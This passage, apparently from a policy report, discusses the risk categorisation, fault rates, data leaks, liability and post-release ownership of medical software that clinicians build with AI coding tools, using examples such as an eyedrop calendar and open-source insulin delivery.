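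Damoun Nassehi, a Norwegian doctor with no formal training in software engineering, is closer to the builders this debate is about. *Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes a chatbot that took a patient's history before the appointment. Nassehi built it almost entirely by prompting, ran it on a server that complied with European data protection law, and used it with about 20 patients over a month in autumn 2025. It seemed most useful for written consultations and for patients with psychological or social concerns. Nassehi then dropped it because it was a burden to run and simpler alternatives were available.

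Nothing in the abstract suggests that the chatbot harmed anyone, but 20 patients are too few to tell. If it had failed badly with one patient in 100, there would have been an 82% chance of seeing no failure in 20 consultations. Most clinician-built tools have this problem. A company with 50,000 users will hear about a fault that affects one in 1,000, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a week with a private tool might wait a year to see it.

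The surgical nomogram mentioned earlier had a more formal test. Jun, Ryu and Yoo (2025), in *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model*, used one institution's records of a type of laser eye surgery. They had ChatGPT-4 fit a formula to predict the focusing error left after surgery, keeping a quarter of the data aside to check it, and then asked for code for a web page that would apply the formula. Checking the formula against the data set aside is a good test, and better than most home-made tools get. But it doesn't test the web page, which could still accept a measurement typed without its minus sign, the kind of fault Huckvale and colleagues found in 42 of 46 apps.

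*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes a tool that a medical physicist built to track the radioactive seeds that doctors implant to treat cancer. Five people from one department rated how easy it was to use. The paper acknowledges that no outside engineer reviewed the code and that there were no automated tests. The physicist and the users tested the functions by hand. The physicist's team also used programs to measure the structure of the code, but they warn other departments not to treat good scores as clinical validation. They say nobody has established whether the tool will stay correct and secure over the years.

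An inventory tool for radioactive seeds is administrative and probably has no IMDRF category, but it still has to count the seeds correctly. Its accuracy in 2030 will depend on whether someone updates it.

### How often AI-written code has faults

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi collect several measurements of faults in AI-written code, including a security test by the company Veracode and an audit of apps on a vibe-coding platform. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test a coding agent on larger tasks.

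| What the researchers tested | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,689 programs for 89 scenarios where security flaws are common (2022) | GitHub Copilot | About 40% had a known type of vulnerability |
| Security of generated code (Veracode, 2025) | More than 100 models | 45% of the code had a flaw from a standard list of ten serious web security risks |
| Recommended software packages (2025) | 16 models | 19.7% of the packages did not exist |
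| 200 feature requests from real projects (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | Claude 4 Sonnet, running as an agent | 61% of solutions worked; 10.5% were secure |
| 1,645 finished apps on one platform | Not stated | About 10% leaked personal data; about 70% had a key database protection switched off |

Most programs rely on packages of ready-made code that the builder downloads, and AI models sometimes name packages that don't exist. If a model keeps inventing the same name, an attacker can register it and fill the package with malicious code. In the 2025 study, 43% of the invented names recurred in predictable patterns. Someone who can't read code is unlikely to notice that one of 30 packages shouldn't be there.

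These percentages don't measure the chance that a clinician's tool will be faulty. The Copilot researchers chose situations that invite security flaws, and Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which human programmers had previously introduced vulnerabilities. Coding models have also improved greatly since 2025, so a current one would almost certainly complete more of the tasks. A security flaw also matters only if there is something to attack. The injection-interval calculator stores no patient data, so an ordinary flaw in it might cause no harm.

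The most useful result for clinicians is probably that the agent's solutions worked six times as often as they were secure. A doctor who clicks through an app sees only whether it works, not whether it is secure.

In code that runs a language model, the model's output is a second source of error. Loading Dose AI summarises a study at five London hospitals in which 12 resident doctors reviewed 1,294 discharge summaries without being told who had written them. GPT-4o mini drafted 645 and clinicians wrote the rest. The reviewers flagged omissions in 23.5% of reviews of AI drafts and 39.8% of reviews of clinicians' summaries. Unsupported statements were about equally common, at 6.0% and 6.9%.

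So a summarising tool in category I, or in no category, can leave something out in almost a quarter of cases and still do better than the doctors it replaces. The study did not measure patient outcomes, and a smaller study of a different model at the Mayo Clinic found the AI narratives less complete than the clinicians'. People can evidently measure error rates for a particular tool in a particular setting, but they can't infer those rates from the tool's category.

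### Serious failures by tools with no category

The clearest failures so far involve patient data, and several of the tools may not even be medical devices.

In May 2026 the security company Red Access reported on apps that people had made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. It found about 380,000 publicly accessible items, including about 5,000 apps that exposed potentially sensitive information, according to eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data*. That share, just over 1%, isn't a failure rate, because many of the items presumably held nothing private. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) mentions a hospital app that exposed summaries of doctor-patient conversations, patients' complaints and staff schedules. OECD's incident monitor lists the findings in *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026)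 and describes the builders as often non-experts.

*An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes a worse case, from a medical practice. During an appointment, someone at the practice explained that they had watched a video about building software with AI and had then replaced their patient management system with one of their own. They used a coding agent, imported all their existing patient data and published the application on the internet. Tobias Brunner, a Swiss software developer, later examined it and had full access to every patient's record within 30 minutes, according to *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, a commentary on the case. The database had no access control. The application also sent recordings of appointments to two AI services for summaries.

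Brunner doesn't name the practice, and his account is the only source for the story. If it is accurate, he could both read and change the records. A stranger could have deleted a penicillin allergy from a patient's record, and the next doctor to prescribe that patient an antibiotic would have had no reason to doubt the record.

Administrative software has no medical purpose, so most of this system would have no IMDRF category, and its summaries would be in category I at most. N81 says it does not cover every relevant risk and gives data privacy breaches as an example. That limit is reasonable for a document about medical devices, but a clinician who learns that a tool is "not a device" could easily assume it is harmless.

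### High stakes without a company

Automated insulin delivery is the opposite case. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm tells a pump how much insulin to give. Too much insulin can kill a sleeping patient. If we apply the IMDRF's table to the algorithm, it treats patients in a serious or critical situation, which means category III or IV. (It may not strictly be SaMD, because it controls a pump.)

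For years, people with type 1 diabetes and their families have built their own automated insulin delivery systems by connecting a commercial pump and sensor to free software that volunteers write and publish. Nobody sold the software or had a manufacturer's legal duties for it.

Burnside and colleagues (2022) tested one of these systems in the CREATE trial, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 97 people in New Zealand, 48 of them children aged 7 to 15, to 24 weeks with either a version of the open-source app AndroidAPS or a pump and sensor without automation. The main outcome was the share of time in the last two weeks that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

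| | Open-source system (44 people) | Pump and sensor only (53 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in range at the end | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Severe low blood sugar | None | None |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | None | None |

After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 21 minutes more a day in the target range. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

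These results are very good, but the trial had limits. It was too small to rule out rare but severe harm, and everyone knew which treatment they had. The researchers also supplied the system, so the trial tested the volunteers' software but not whether patients could assemble the system at home. Home assembly can go wrong, and in May 2019 the FDA warned patients about unauthorised diabetes systems after one person's combination of devices gave them too much insulin and they needed medical treatment.

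The software did well because the community took on much of the work a manufacturer would have done. It limited how much insulin the algorithm could add. Each change the algorithm makes to the pump's rate lasts only a short time, so if the phone stops working, the pump soon returns to the rate the patient and doctor programmed. AndroidAPS only makes suggestions at first, and new users must complete a series of tasks before it will control the pump by itself. The code is public, and the people who write it often depend on it to stay alive, so they have a strong reason to fix bugs. The pumps and sensors also came from companies that had tested them and built in alarms.

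Tidepool, a US non-profit organisation, later developed the volunteers' iPhone app, Loop, into a regulated product. It applied to the FDA in 2020, and the agency cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. As the manufacturer, Tidepool has to handle complaints, control changes and report incidents. The volunteers' version remains available to people who want to build it themselves.

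The community had years of experience, thousands of users, experienced programmers and public documentation, so its example doesn't show that amateurs can safely build category IV software. A doctor with a private calculator has none of these advantages, although the calculator's category is much lower. Clinicians may also have less incentive than these patients to find faults, because they don't receive the insulin themselves.

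### Have risk classes lost their meaning?

Robert Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026) that the FDA's risk classes no longer usefully measure risk. Kim thinks that AI does not belong among medical devices and might be better regulated as a drug or by a new FDA centre.

The classes began with 18 questions that the FDA gave its expert panels in 1975, shortly before the modern device law. The panels were to ask them about each device, including whether it sustained life and whether anyone knew enough to write an adequate safety standard for it. Today the maker proposes one of several thousand product types, mainly on the basis of intended use, and the device takes the class of that type. Kim objects that this ignores how the device works. An image analyser that uses deep learning to find the boundaries of organs can be in the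 same type as one that only lets a doctor adjust the brightness.

In Kim's best example, an AI product that analyses snoring and one that helps doctors assess a stroke within six hours are both in class II. Of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list, only 16 (1.3%) are in class III, compared with 22% of all devices that the FDA authorised from 2016 to 2024, excluding those exempt from review. The five biggest product types for AI devices contain nearly half of them, and none has special controls that deal with AI.

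The stroke and snoring example is a good argument against the US classes but not against the IMDRF's categories. N12 puts software that analyses brain scans during a stroke in category IV, and would put a snoring analyser well below it. The low share of AI devices in class III could mean that the FDA underestimates the risks of AI, or that companies avoid building products that would need a class III review, which Kim also considers likely. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how often devices in each class hurt people.

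UpDoc's 510(k) application included evidence from software, security and usability tests, so Kim goes too far in describing the route as having "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise". But Kim is right that clinical evidence is rare. One study cited in the article found that only 3% of authorised AI devices disclosed a clinical trial.

The complaint about technology also applies to N12, because it leaves technology out by design. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which became less accurate on images from outside the data their makers had used. About half of the systems lost five percentage points or less, and a few lost more than 20. A hospital that borrows another hospital's tool could therefore get more wrong answers from it, even though the code, purpose and category are the same.

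Kim wants risk classes to reflect novelty and complexity as well as the seriousness of the medical task, with a higher class by default for any device that depends on a machine-learned model. Among clinician-built tools, this would raise the class of the symptom chatbot and the record summary, but not the eyedrop calendar or the interval calculator, which run on fixed rules. Kim treats ordinary software as the easier case because someone can review the code, but in vibe coding often nobody does. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi point out that programmers have always relied on some code they haven't read, such as other people's packages, but a vibe coder hasn't read the code of the tool itself.

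### A category is only the first step

Defenders of the categories can reply that Kim expects the wrong thing from them. A category decides how much scrutiny a product gets. The maker then has to estimate how likely the product is to cause harm, under ISO 14971, and reduce that likelihood. Similarly, building codes set stricter fire rules for a hospital than for a garden shed before anyone inspects the wiring.

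Kim's own account of the Therac-25 fits this reply. This radiotherapy machine killed several patients in the 1980s with massive overdoses. Its makers had reused software from an older machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. Kim complains that the machine shares a product type with a simple clamp that holds the patient's head still. The grouping does look absurd, but a higher class would have saved lives only if it had led someone to test the reused software properly.

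The reply is convincing for a company with a quality system, because the category would be only a small part of its risk file. The company would also list a mistyped carbohydrate value as a hazard, estimate how often patients make that mistake, add a limit to the input field and record a test of the limit.

A clinician working alone may never take the second step. The surgeon with a private tool in the US is exempt from the quality system that would require it, and nobody will ask a European doctor for it if the hospital doesn't know about the tool. The tool's only risk assessment is then its category, which was never meant to serve as one. This makes Kim's criticism more serious for a doctor's calculator than for the commercial AI devices Kim wrote about.

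### Would two people choose the same category?

A category can't predict harm well if it depends on who assigns it. There appears to be no published study in which several people independently categorised the same software under N12, so nobody knows how often they would agree. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi plan to test agreement on their own tiers with a collection of real tools.

According to Kim's history of the FDA, the panels that used the 18 questions had little guidance on how to weigh them and applied them inconsistently. Adding novelty, complexity or the builder's competence to the categories might capture more of the real risk, but each new factor would also give people another reason to disagree about a tool's category. Even with N12's two factors, the interval calculator could fall anywhere from outside the framework to category III.

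Researchers could run an inexpensive study of agreement by giving 20 definition statements to ten clinicians and ten regulators and comparing their answers. They could then repeat the exercise with only the tools, to see how much of the agreement comes from the statements' wording. Agreement would probably be highest for programs that plainly diagnose a disease and lowest for the small aids that clinicians build most often.

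### No recorded injuries, and why that proves little

As of December 2026, there seems to be no recorded case of a clinician-built AI tool physically harming a patient. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi found no report of an incident with a vibe-coded clinical tool in the peer-reviewed literature or in MAUDE, the FDA's database of reports about device problems. They think this is mainly because the practice is new, since the first such tools appeared in journals only in 2025.

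The tools may also be fairly safe. Many are small, their builders understand the medicine, and a doctor who recently built a calculator is probably watching it. Nobody can tell whether zero reports is a good result without knowing how many tools exist or how often people use them.

But injuries would probably go unrecorded. MAUDE depends on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others, and a private tool has no brand name, no product type and often no manufacturer with a duty to report. The US exemption covers incidents involving the builder's own patients. The person who made the mistake may also be the only one who knows the tool exists.

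Many of these tools' errors would be mistaken for something else. Suppose the interval calculator wrongly delays an injection by two weeks, and the patient's sight gets worse. Retinal disease often gets worse anyway, so people may not investigate. If someone does, the notes will show that a doctor chose a long interval, and the hospital will probably record an error of judgement or no error at all.

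Even a thorough investigator would have trouble connecting the injury with AI. An AI-written program looks like any other to its users, and incident forms don't usually have a field for who wrote the code. If the builder has since asked the model for a new version and kept no copy of the old one, the mistake may be impossible to reproduce.

Nearly all the known failures of home-made medical software are about privacy, possibly because data leaks are easier to find than treatment errors. An outsider can scan thousands of websites without anyone's cooperation. Red Access could find a hospital's exposed app this way, but such a scan would not show that a patient had an injection two weeks late.

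## Who could carry a manufacturer's duties?

Four parties could do a manufacturer's work for a clinician-built tool: the clinician, the hospital, the company whose platform writes or hosts the code, and the developer of the AI model behind that platform. Only the hospital can do most of the work, but it has to know the tool exists. The platform company and the model developer can make tools safer in general, but neither knows what a particular eye unit prescribes.

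### The clinician

The builder is best placed to carry out some duties. The builder knows which patients and decisions the tool is for, and so can write the statement of intended use, think of awkward test cases, write instructions and warn colleagues about known faults. For a small tool, this might take a day or two, which is short by the standards of device regulation but far longer than the fifteen minutes it took to build the injection-interval calculator.

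Professional rules already require doctors to do part of this work. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, expects them to work within the limits of their competence, act promptly if they think patients are at risk, and be open with patients when something goes wrong. The limit on competence is a problem for vibe coding, because an eye surgeon who is competent to decide how a patient should taper a steroid drop may not be competent to tell whether a program calculates the taper correctly. The regulator usually learns of a doctor's mistake from a complaint, so its oversight can't replace checking the software before use.

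The IMDRF also accepts that a clinician can be a manufacturer. Its *Personalized Medical Devices* (2023), or N58, covers devices for individual patients and devices that hospitals and clinicians make where they treat people, for example with a 3D printer. Some countries exempt such makers from the usual rules. N58 recommends that an exempt hospital or health professional still keep a quality management system, justify the clinical need, document the design, report adverse events and correct faults. This is more lenient towards individuals than the EU exemption, which covers only institutions, but it gives a doctor working alone almost the same duties as a large hospital.

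A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, and so caused an injury. A doctor who builds a tool could fall short by making it badly or by trusting an answer that a careful doctor would have questioned. Courts regularly judge misplaced trust, but when a tool is badly made, it isn't obvious whether they should compare the builder with a reasonable doctor or a reasonable software developer. Few doctors would find a subtle bug, so a builder held to the doctor's standard would often escape liability. A lot of vibe coding would fall below the developer's standard.

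Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that AI is entering medicine faster than malpractice law can adapt, and that the standard of care may come to include AI. That change would mostly affect doctors who ignore established products, because a court is unlikely to find that a reasonable doctor would have built their own calculator.

Patients who sue over AI may also struggle to find out how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm, according to Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief. The parties may blame one another, and their contracts may have shifted the liability. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues. Blame is harder to shift when a tool has a single builder, but a builder who kept no prompts or old versions may be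 unable to explain what the tool did at the time of the alleged harm.

A 2024 EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and lets injured people claim for a defect without proving negligence. It applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it might not cover a surgeon who shares a calendar as a favour.

A malpractice policy typically covers professional services to patients. If a clinician shared a tool with a colleague and it harmed the colleague's patient, the insurer could argue that the tool was a product and refuse to pay. The clinician can easily ask the insurer about this by email before sharing the tool. In England, an NHS hospital's indemnity scheme generally covers its employees' clinical work, but a doctor who used a tool against the hospital's rules could still face disciplinary action.

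*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AI is making it less clear what counts as negligence and that doctors want legal protection. Such protection is reasonable for a doctor who uses a company's product as instructed, because the patient can still sue the company. If the doctor built the tool, the same protection could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

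Liability gives a builder a reason to be careful, but it doesn't provide anyone else to check the work or respond to problems when the builder is away.

### The hospital

A hospital can provide both. It is still there after a doctor leaves, it employs pharmacists and IT staff as well as doctors, and it can order people to stop using a tool. To act as the manufacturer of the tools its staff build, it would need at least the following.

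| What the hospital needs | What this means for the Cataract Calendar |
|---|---|
| A register of tools | An entry with the calendar's purpose, users, drugs and data, and where its code is |
| A named owner | A current employee who answers questions and arranges changes, with a deputy |
| A second reviewer | Someone other than the builder who compares sample timetables with prescriptions before release and after each change |
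| Power to withdraw a tool | A way to switch the calendar off the same day, which means the hospital has to control the account that hosts it |

The staff time needed depends on how many tools a hospital has and how dangerous they could be. A hospital that spends five hours a year on each of 100 small tools needs 500 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job. A symptom chatbot for patients could take as many hours by itself.

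**England's clinical safety standards** already divide this work between a maker (DCB0129) and a hospital (DCB0160). The hospital's part includes managing the risk when staff change or retire a system. Both standards require a hazard log, in which a team lists the ways the system could hurt a patient and how it will control each one. In the safety case, the team then explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Clinical Safety Officer must be a registered clinician. NHS guidance suggests scoring each hazard for severity and also for likelihood, which an IMDRF category leaves out.

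A hospital that buys a product can start from the supplier's safety case, but if its own staff build the product, the hospital has to do the work under both standards. That is a lot of work for a date calculator, though its hazard log could fit on a page. The bigger problem is that in a small department, one surgeon may be the builder, the owner and the safety officer.

**US hospitals** have voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance, published in September 2025, is on responsible use of AI and covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

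The guidance encourages hospitals to report safety events confidentially to outside organisations, so that others can learn from them. This would be especially useful for vibe-coded tools, because two surgeons who ask the same model for the same calculator might well get the same mistake. But the guidance is about AI tools, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover a calendar with fixed rules, even if an AI model wrote the code.

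Hospitals also need rules for AI tools they don't provide. Pungitore and Mosier call for policies that set expectations about appropriate use, privacy, security and accountability for these tools. Moore (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Agentic AI are Changing Strategy for Commercial AI Adoption*, says a health system whose staff build software needs controlled places to develop it, access to models, ways to evaluate the results, security controls, and teams that can turn prototypes into dependable systems. Moore suggests building narrow administrative tools internally but thinks a high-risk clinical application might justify a well-validated commercial product. That seems a good way to divide the work. But neither source reports results from a hospital that has tried such a programme, and a rural clinic with one IT contractor could not afford most of Moore's list.

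Hospitals' representatives have looked to suppliers for much of this work. In December 2025 the American Hospital Association asked the FDA for risk-based standards that vendors and developers would follow when evaluating AI devices after release (AHA, 2025). It also asked for help with incentives and infrastructure. If the developer is a hospital's own surgeon, those standards would apply to one of the hospital's employees.

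US law also gives hospitals a reason to avoid involvement with these tools, because the exemption for a doctor's own practice doesn't clearly cover a hospital that takes one over. But a hospital could probably list a tool, review it and reserve the right to switch it off without becoming its manufacturer, since it would not be taking over all responsibility for making and distributing it. Still, knowing about a tool might make the hospital easier to sue if the tool is faulty.

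### The company whose platform writes or hosts the code

A company that sells tools isn't usually responsible for what its customers make with them, but N58 describes an exception. A supplier might sell a hospital everything it needs to print one kind of surgical guide: the printer, raw material, design software, finishing equipment and instructions. The IMDRF calls this package, together with the device it produces, a "medical device production system". It recommends treating the supplier as a device manufacturer and giving the system the same risk class as the device.

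The supplier has to show that the whole process consistently produces safe devices when hospital staff follow the instructions. It also has to get any approval the law requires before hospitals use the system. A regulator can limit such systems to low-risk devices or require staff to have particular credentials.

The supplier and the hospital can then divide the continuing work in one of three ways:

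- The supplier runs the system at the hospital and stays responsible for the devices it produces.
- The supplier runs it for an agreed period, then hands responsibility to the hospital.
- The supplier installs and maintains it, but the hospital is responsible for the devices from the start.

A hospital that takes responsibility for the device may need its own approval, but the regulator could shorten the assessment because it has already examined the system. A hospital that uses the system to make something else could become a manufacturer and have to meet all the requirements.

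A general coding platform lacks most of the features that make this model work. If it had them, the model would suit clinician-built tools very well, because one company's testing could cover hundreds of builders.

| Feature | System for printing surgical guides | General coding platform |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One type of medical device | Anything from a shop website to a symptom chatbot |
| Users | Specific staff at a health facility | Anyone with an account |
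| Consistency | The supplier tests the process within set limits | The same prompt can produce different code, and the vendor can change the model |
| Instructions | Steps for making that device | General advice on building apps |
| Risk class | The class of the device | No single class, because the products vary |

N58 all but rules out comparing a coding platform to a production system, since a production system is not meant to be "a production tool for universal manufacture of medical devices". In the same document, the IMDRF says it doesn't usually treat the raw material for a 3D printer as a device, because regulating the material wouldn't ensure that the finished products were safe. Dental filling resin can be a device, because its maker has tested it for a specific use and tells the dentist how to mix and cure it. A coding platform is much more like the printer's raw material than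 like the resin.

The model also assumes a physical product. N58 counts software as part of the production process only if it isn't itself a medical device. According to Enzyme, a software vendor, the IMDRF's draft guidance on validating production systems excluded software as a medical device. IMDRF (2023) has since published the final guidance. The working group was still at an early stage with production systems in March 2025, when IMDRF (2025) reported that the group had proposed exploring case studies of them.

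A narrower product could fit the idea behind N58, though not its exact terms. Suppose a company sold eye units a system for building eyedrop timetables. A surgeon would describe the unit's usual prescriptions, and an AI model would turn the description into settings for a scheduling program that the company had already tested. The settings could vary only within fixed limits, such as one to four drugs and up to eight weeks of treatment. N58 calls limits like these a "design envelope" when a manufacturer matches a device to a patient's anatomy. The company would be responsible for every timetable tool within the limits. Surgeons could no longer add whatever they liked, and enough eye units would have to buy the system to make the testing worthwhile.

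General platforms could take on some of a manufacturer's duties without becoming manufacturers. They could save every prompt and version, scan for suspicious packages, switch database protection on by default, and ask each user to name someone to take over the account. These features would cost little per user and might have prevented some of the data leaks that Red Access found. But the people who run a platform can't tell whether a patient should take steroid drops for two weeks or four, and they may not know that an app is medical.

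### The developer of the underlying AI model

The model's developer is even further from the patient. If the clinician's tool runs on fixed code, the model is no longer used once the code is finished, so its developer has nothing left to monitor. The developer matters much more to a tool like the symptom chatbot, which calls the model every time a patient types a question.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether model developers could help by submitting voluntary "foundation model device master files". It asks because, as MedTech Dive explains, when a company builds a device on somebody else's model, neither the company nor the FDA may know how the model works. According to Hall Render, the model can affect when the device refuses to answer, how it formats its answers and which version is running, all of which can matter for safety.

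The FDA already uses master files for other devices. A supplier sends the agency confidential information, and with the supplier's permission, a device maker can refer to it without seeing it. According to Innolitics, the file for an AI model might describe the architecture, the sources of the training data and the developer's promises about updates. The FDA could consult one file while reviewing several devices that run on the same model.

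A master file would not transfer responsibility from a device's sponsor. Submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each sponsor would still have to demonstrate its device's safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA also wants advice on how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), so it expects device makers to watch for changes they did not make.

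This idea does not seem to account for clinicians who build their own tools. A master file helps people who apply to the FDA, but a US doctor who builds a tool for their own practice is exempt from applying. The builder of a hay fever chatbot would benefit more from public notice of model changes and long support for old versions. Both would burden the model's developer, because old models take up computing capacity, but they would help thousands of builders at once. The model's developer still couldn't test the finished chatbot, since it doesn't know the builder's instructions, reference documents or patients.

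### What doctors' groups want from developers

Vaidya reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible. Those groups had technology companies in mind rather than a GP who builds a tool on Replit.

The American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a more detailed division at the end of October. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's issue brief gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when they do not control much of its development and deployment. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses,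 which can make a customer pay if somebody sues the vendor.

The AMA treats physicians and developers as separate parties, and its argument depends on the physician's lack of control. A surgeon who built the Cataract Calendar chose its features, wrote the prompts and decided when to release it. By the AMA's reasoning, that surgeon should have both the developer's and the physician's responsibilities, and the hospital should be responsible for deployment. The surgeon would still deserve protection from faults they couldn't control, such as a security hole in the platform.

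The AMA asks for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and for physicians to be full partners in designing and developing AI. These aims are compatible when a company hires a few doctors as advisers, because the company remains responsible for the product. But a doctor who builds a tool alone has no company to take that responsibility, so the two aims conflict.

The framework's opposition to indemnification clauses could help clinician-builders more than its other parts. Online software companies often put these clauses in their standard terms. A hospital's lawyers can negotiate them, but a doctor who clicks "accept" to try out an idea can't.

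### The builder leaves, and then the drops change

Suppose the surgeon who built the Cataract Calendar leaves for another hospital, and nurses in the eye unit keep using it. Two months later, the unit replaces its usual steroid drop, which patients taper over four weeks, with one they take for two. Nobody updates the calendar, so it still prints the four-week timetable unless a nurse remembers to change the settings. Patients may then take the new drop for twice as long as they should, which can raise the pressure in the eye.

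The nurse who prints the first timetable after the change should notice the error if they compare it with the prescription. But the calendar has been right for a year, and people stop checking things that are always right. A patient might notice that the name on the bottle doesn't match the one on the timetable. The surgeon won't notice, because nobody told them about the new drop. The platform will report no fault, since the code still runs as it did in February, and the model's developer isn't involved.

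**Who corrects it?** If the calendar is in the surgeon's personal Lovable account, nobody in the eye unit can edit it, and the unit's quickest option is to replace it with written instructions. If the hospital controls the account, a new owner could ask an AI model to change the default drops, which might take ten minutes. The model might also alter something else, so a second person should compare timetables for several invented patients, with and without diabetes, against the new prescription.

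**Who tells patients?** If the unit operates on 40 people a week and takes two weeks to notice the error, about 80 patients have the wrong timetable. Even if the calendar keeps no records, the hospital can find these patients in its list of operations and phone them. Patients who had surgery before the unit switched drops have a timetable that matches their old drop, so they need a call only if the unit switched for safety reasons. The surgeon no longer has access to these patients' records, and the companies shouldn't have access either.

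| Party | Notices the new regimen | Corrects the calendar | Tells patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon who left | Only if a former colleague mentions it | Yes, if they kept the account, but they can't check it against current practice | No |
| The hospital | Yes, if the unit links prescription changes to its tools | Yes, if it controls the account and has a competent owner | Yes |
| The platform company | No | It can restore an old version or transfer the account | No |
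| The model's developer | No | Its model can rewrite the code when somebody asks | No |

The hospital has the advantage because the change began there. Whoever approved the new drop could have searched the register for tools that mention the old one. The AMA has adopted a similar idea and will press for regular audits of AI tools that review clinical decisions, including extra audits when clinical guidelines change significantly. An eye unit could also add audits to its own calendar after such changes.

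An expiry date would be a useful backup. The calendar could stop printing after six months unless the owner confirmed that the drugs in it were still current. That would be a nuisance on a busy morning, but a nurse is more likely to phone somebody about a timetable that won't print than about one that is out of date. An expiry date would only limit how long a mistake could last, because a dangerous change could still happen a week after the last review.

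None of this helps if the surgeon published the calendar on a public website. The surgeon is then the manufacturer, with no exemption. Clinics other than the old hospital are also printing timetables, and they may have good reasons to keep the old drop. Nobody has a list of the patients, and a notice on the website may be the only way to reach users.

### Strict review and hidden tools

Hospitals can do this work only for tools they know about, and strict review gives builders a reason not to report theirs. If a doctor has to fill in 30 pages for a date calculator and then wait four months for a committee, the doctor will probably use it without submitting it. The hospital then knows less than it would have with no rules, because the rules led the doctor to hide the calculator.

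The survey by Pungitore and Mosier offers weak support for the worry that stricter rules make people hide their use of AI. Almost everyone who answered used outside AI tools when the medical school and hospital provided only one, for clinical documentation. So a lack of approved tools doesn't stop keen clinicians from using AI, but the survey did not test the effect of stricter rules.

Light review with a five-minute form won't find a wrong steroid taper. It might even increase the danger, because a nurse who sees a tool on the hospital's register may assume that somebody has tested it.

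As a made-up example, suppose strict review finds 90% of the serious faults in the tools submitted, but only 20% of builders submit their tools. It would then catch 18% of all serious faults. Light review that finds only 50% would catch 40% if 80% of builders took part. But if half of the builders accepted strict review, it would catch 45% and be the better choice. Nobody seems to have measured how many builders would stay away, so both sides are guessing about which kind of review would catch more faults.

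The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar point about the FDA's plans, warning that poor calibration "in either direction" does harm. It lists slower access to useful tools, less investment and lost American leadership. It also asks the FDA to keep patient safety central, but its list of harms should include injuries from rules that are too weak.

This conflict is limited, because the tools that most need strict review are often the hardest to hide. Patients use a symptom chatbot, and everyone in an eye unit sees the calendar the unit relies on. A hospital can require a full safety case for these tools without leading many clinicians to hide them. The tools that are easy to hide are mostly private aids like the interval calculator, for which a short register entry and a quick check by a colleague would be enough.

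A private dosing calculator is the main exception, since it is easy to hide and could kill someone. A hospital could ask a few questions when a builder lists a tool, such as whether it calculates a dose, whether patients see the output and whether it stores patient data. A "yes" to any of these would lead to a proper review, and the register would show which tools had passed one. The hospital could also promise not to punish people who list a tool late. Some builders of dosing calculators would still not list them, but they would have less reason to hide them.

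A GP who builds tools for their own small practice has no hospital to report to, so the same person builds, owns and reviews them. Two neighbouring practices could review each other's tools, spending an afternoon on it every few months. Each would need permission to switch off the other's tools if that practice's GP fell ill.
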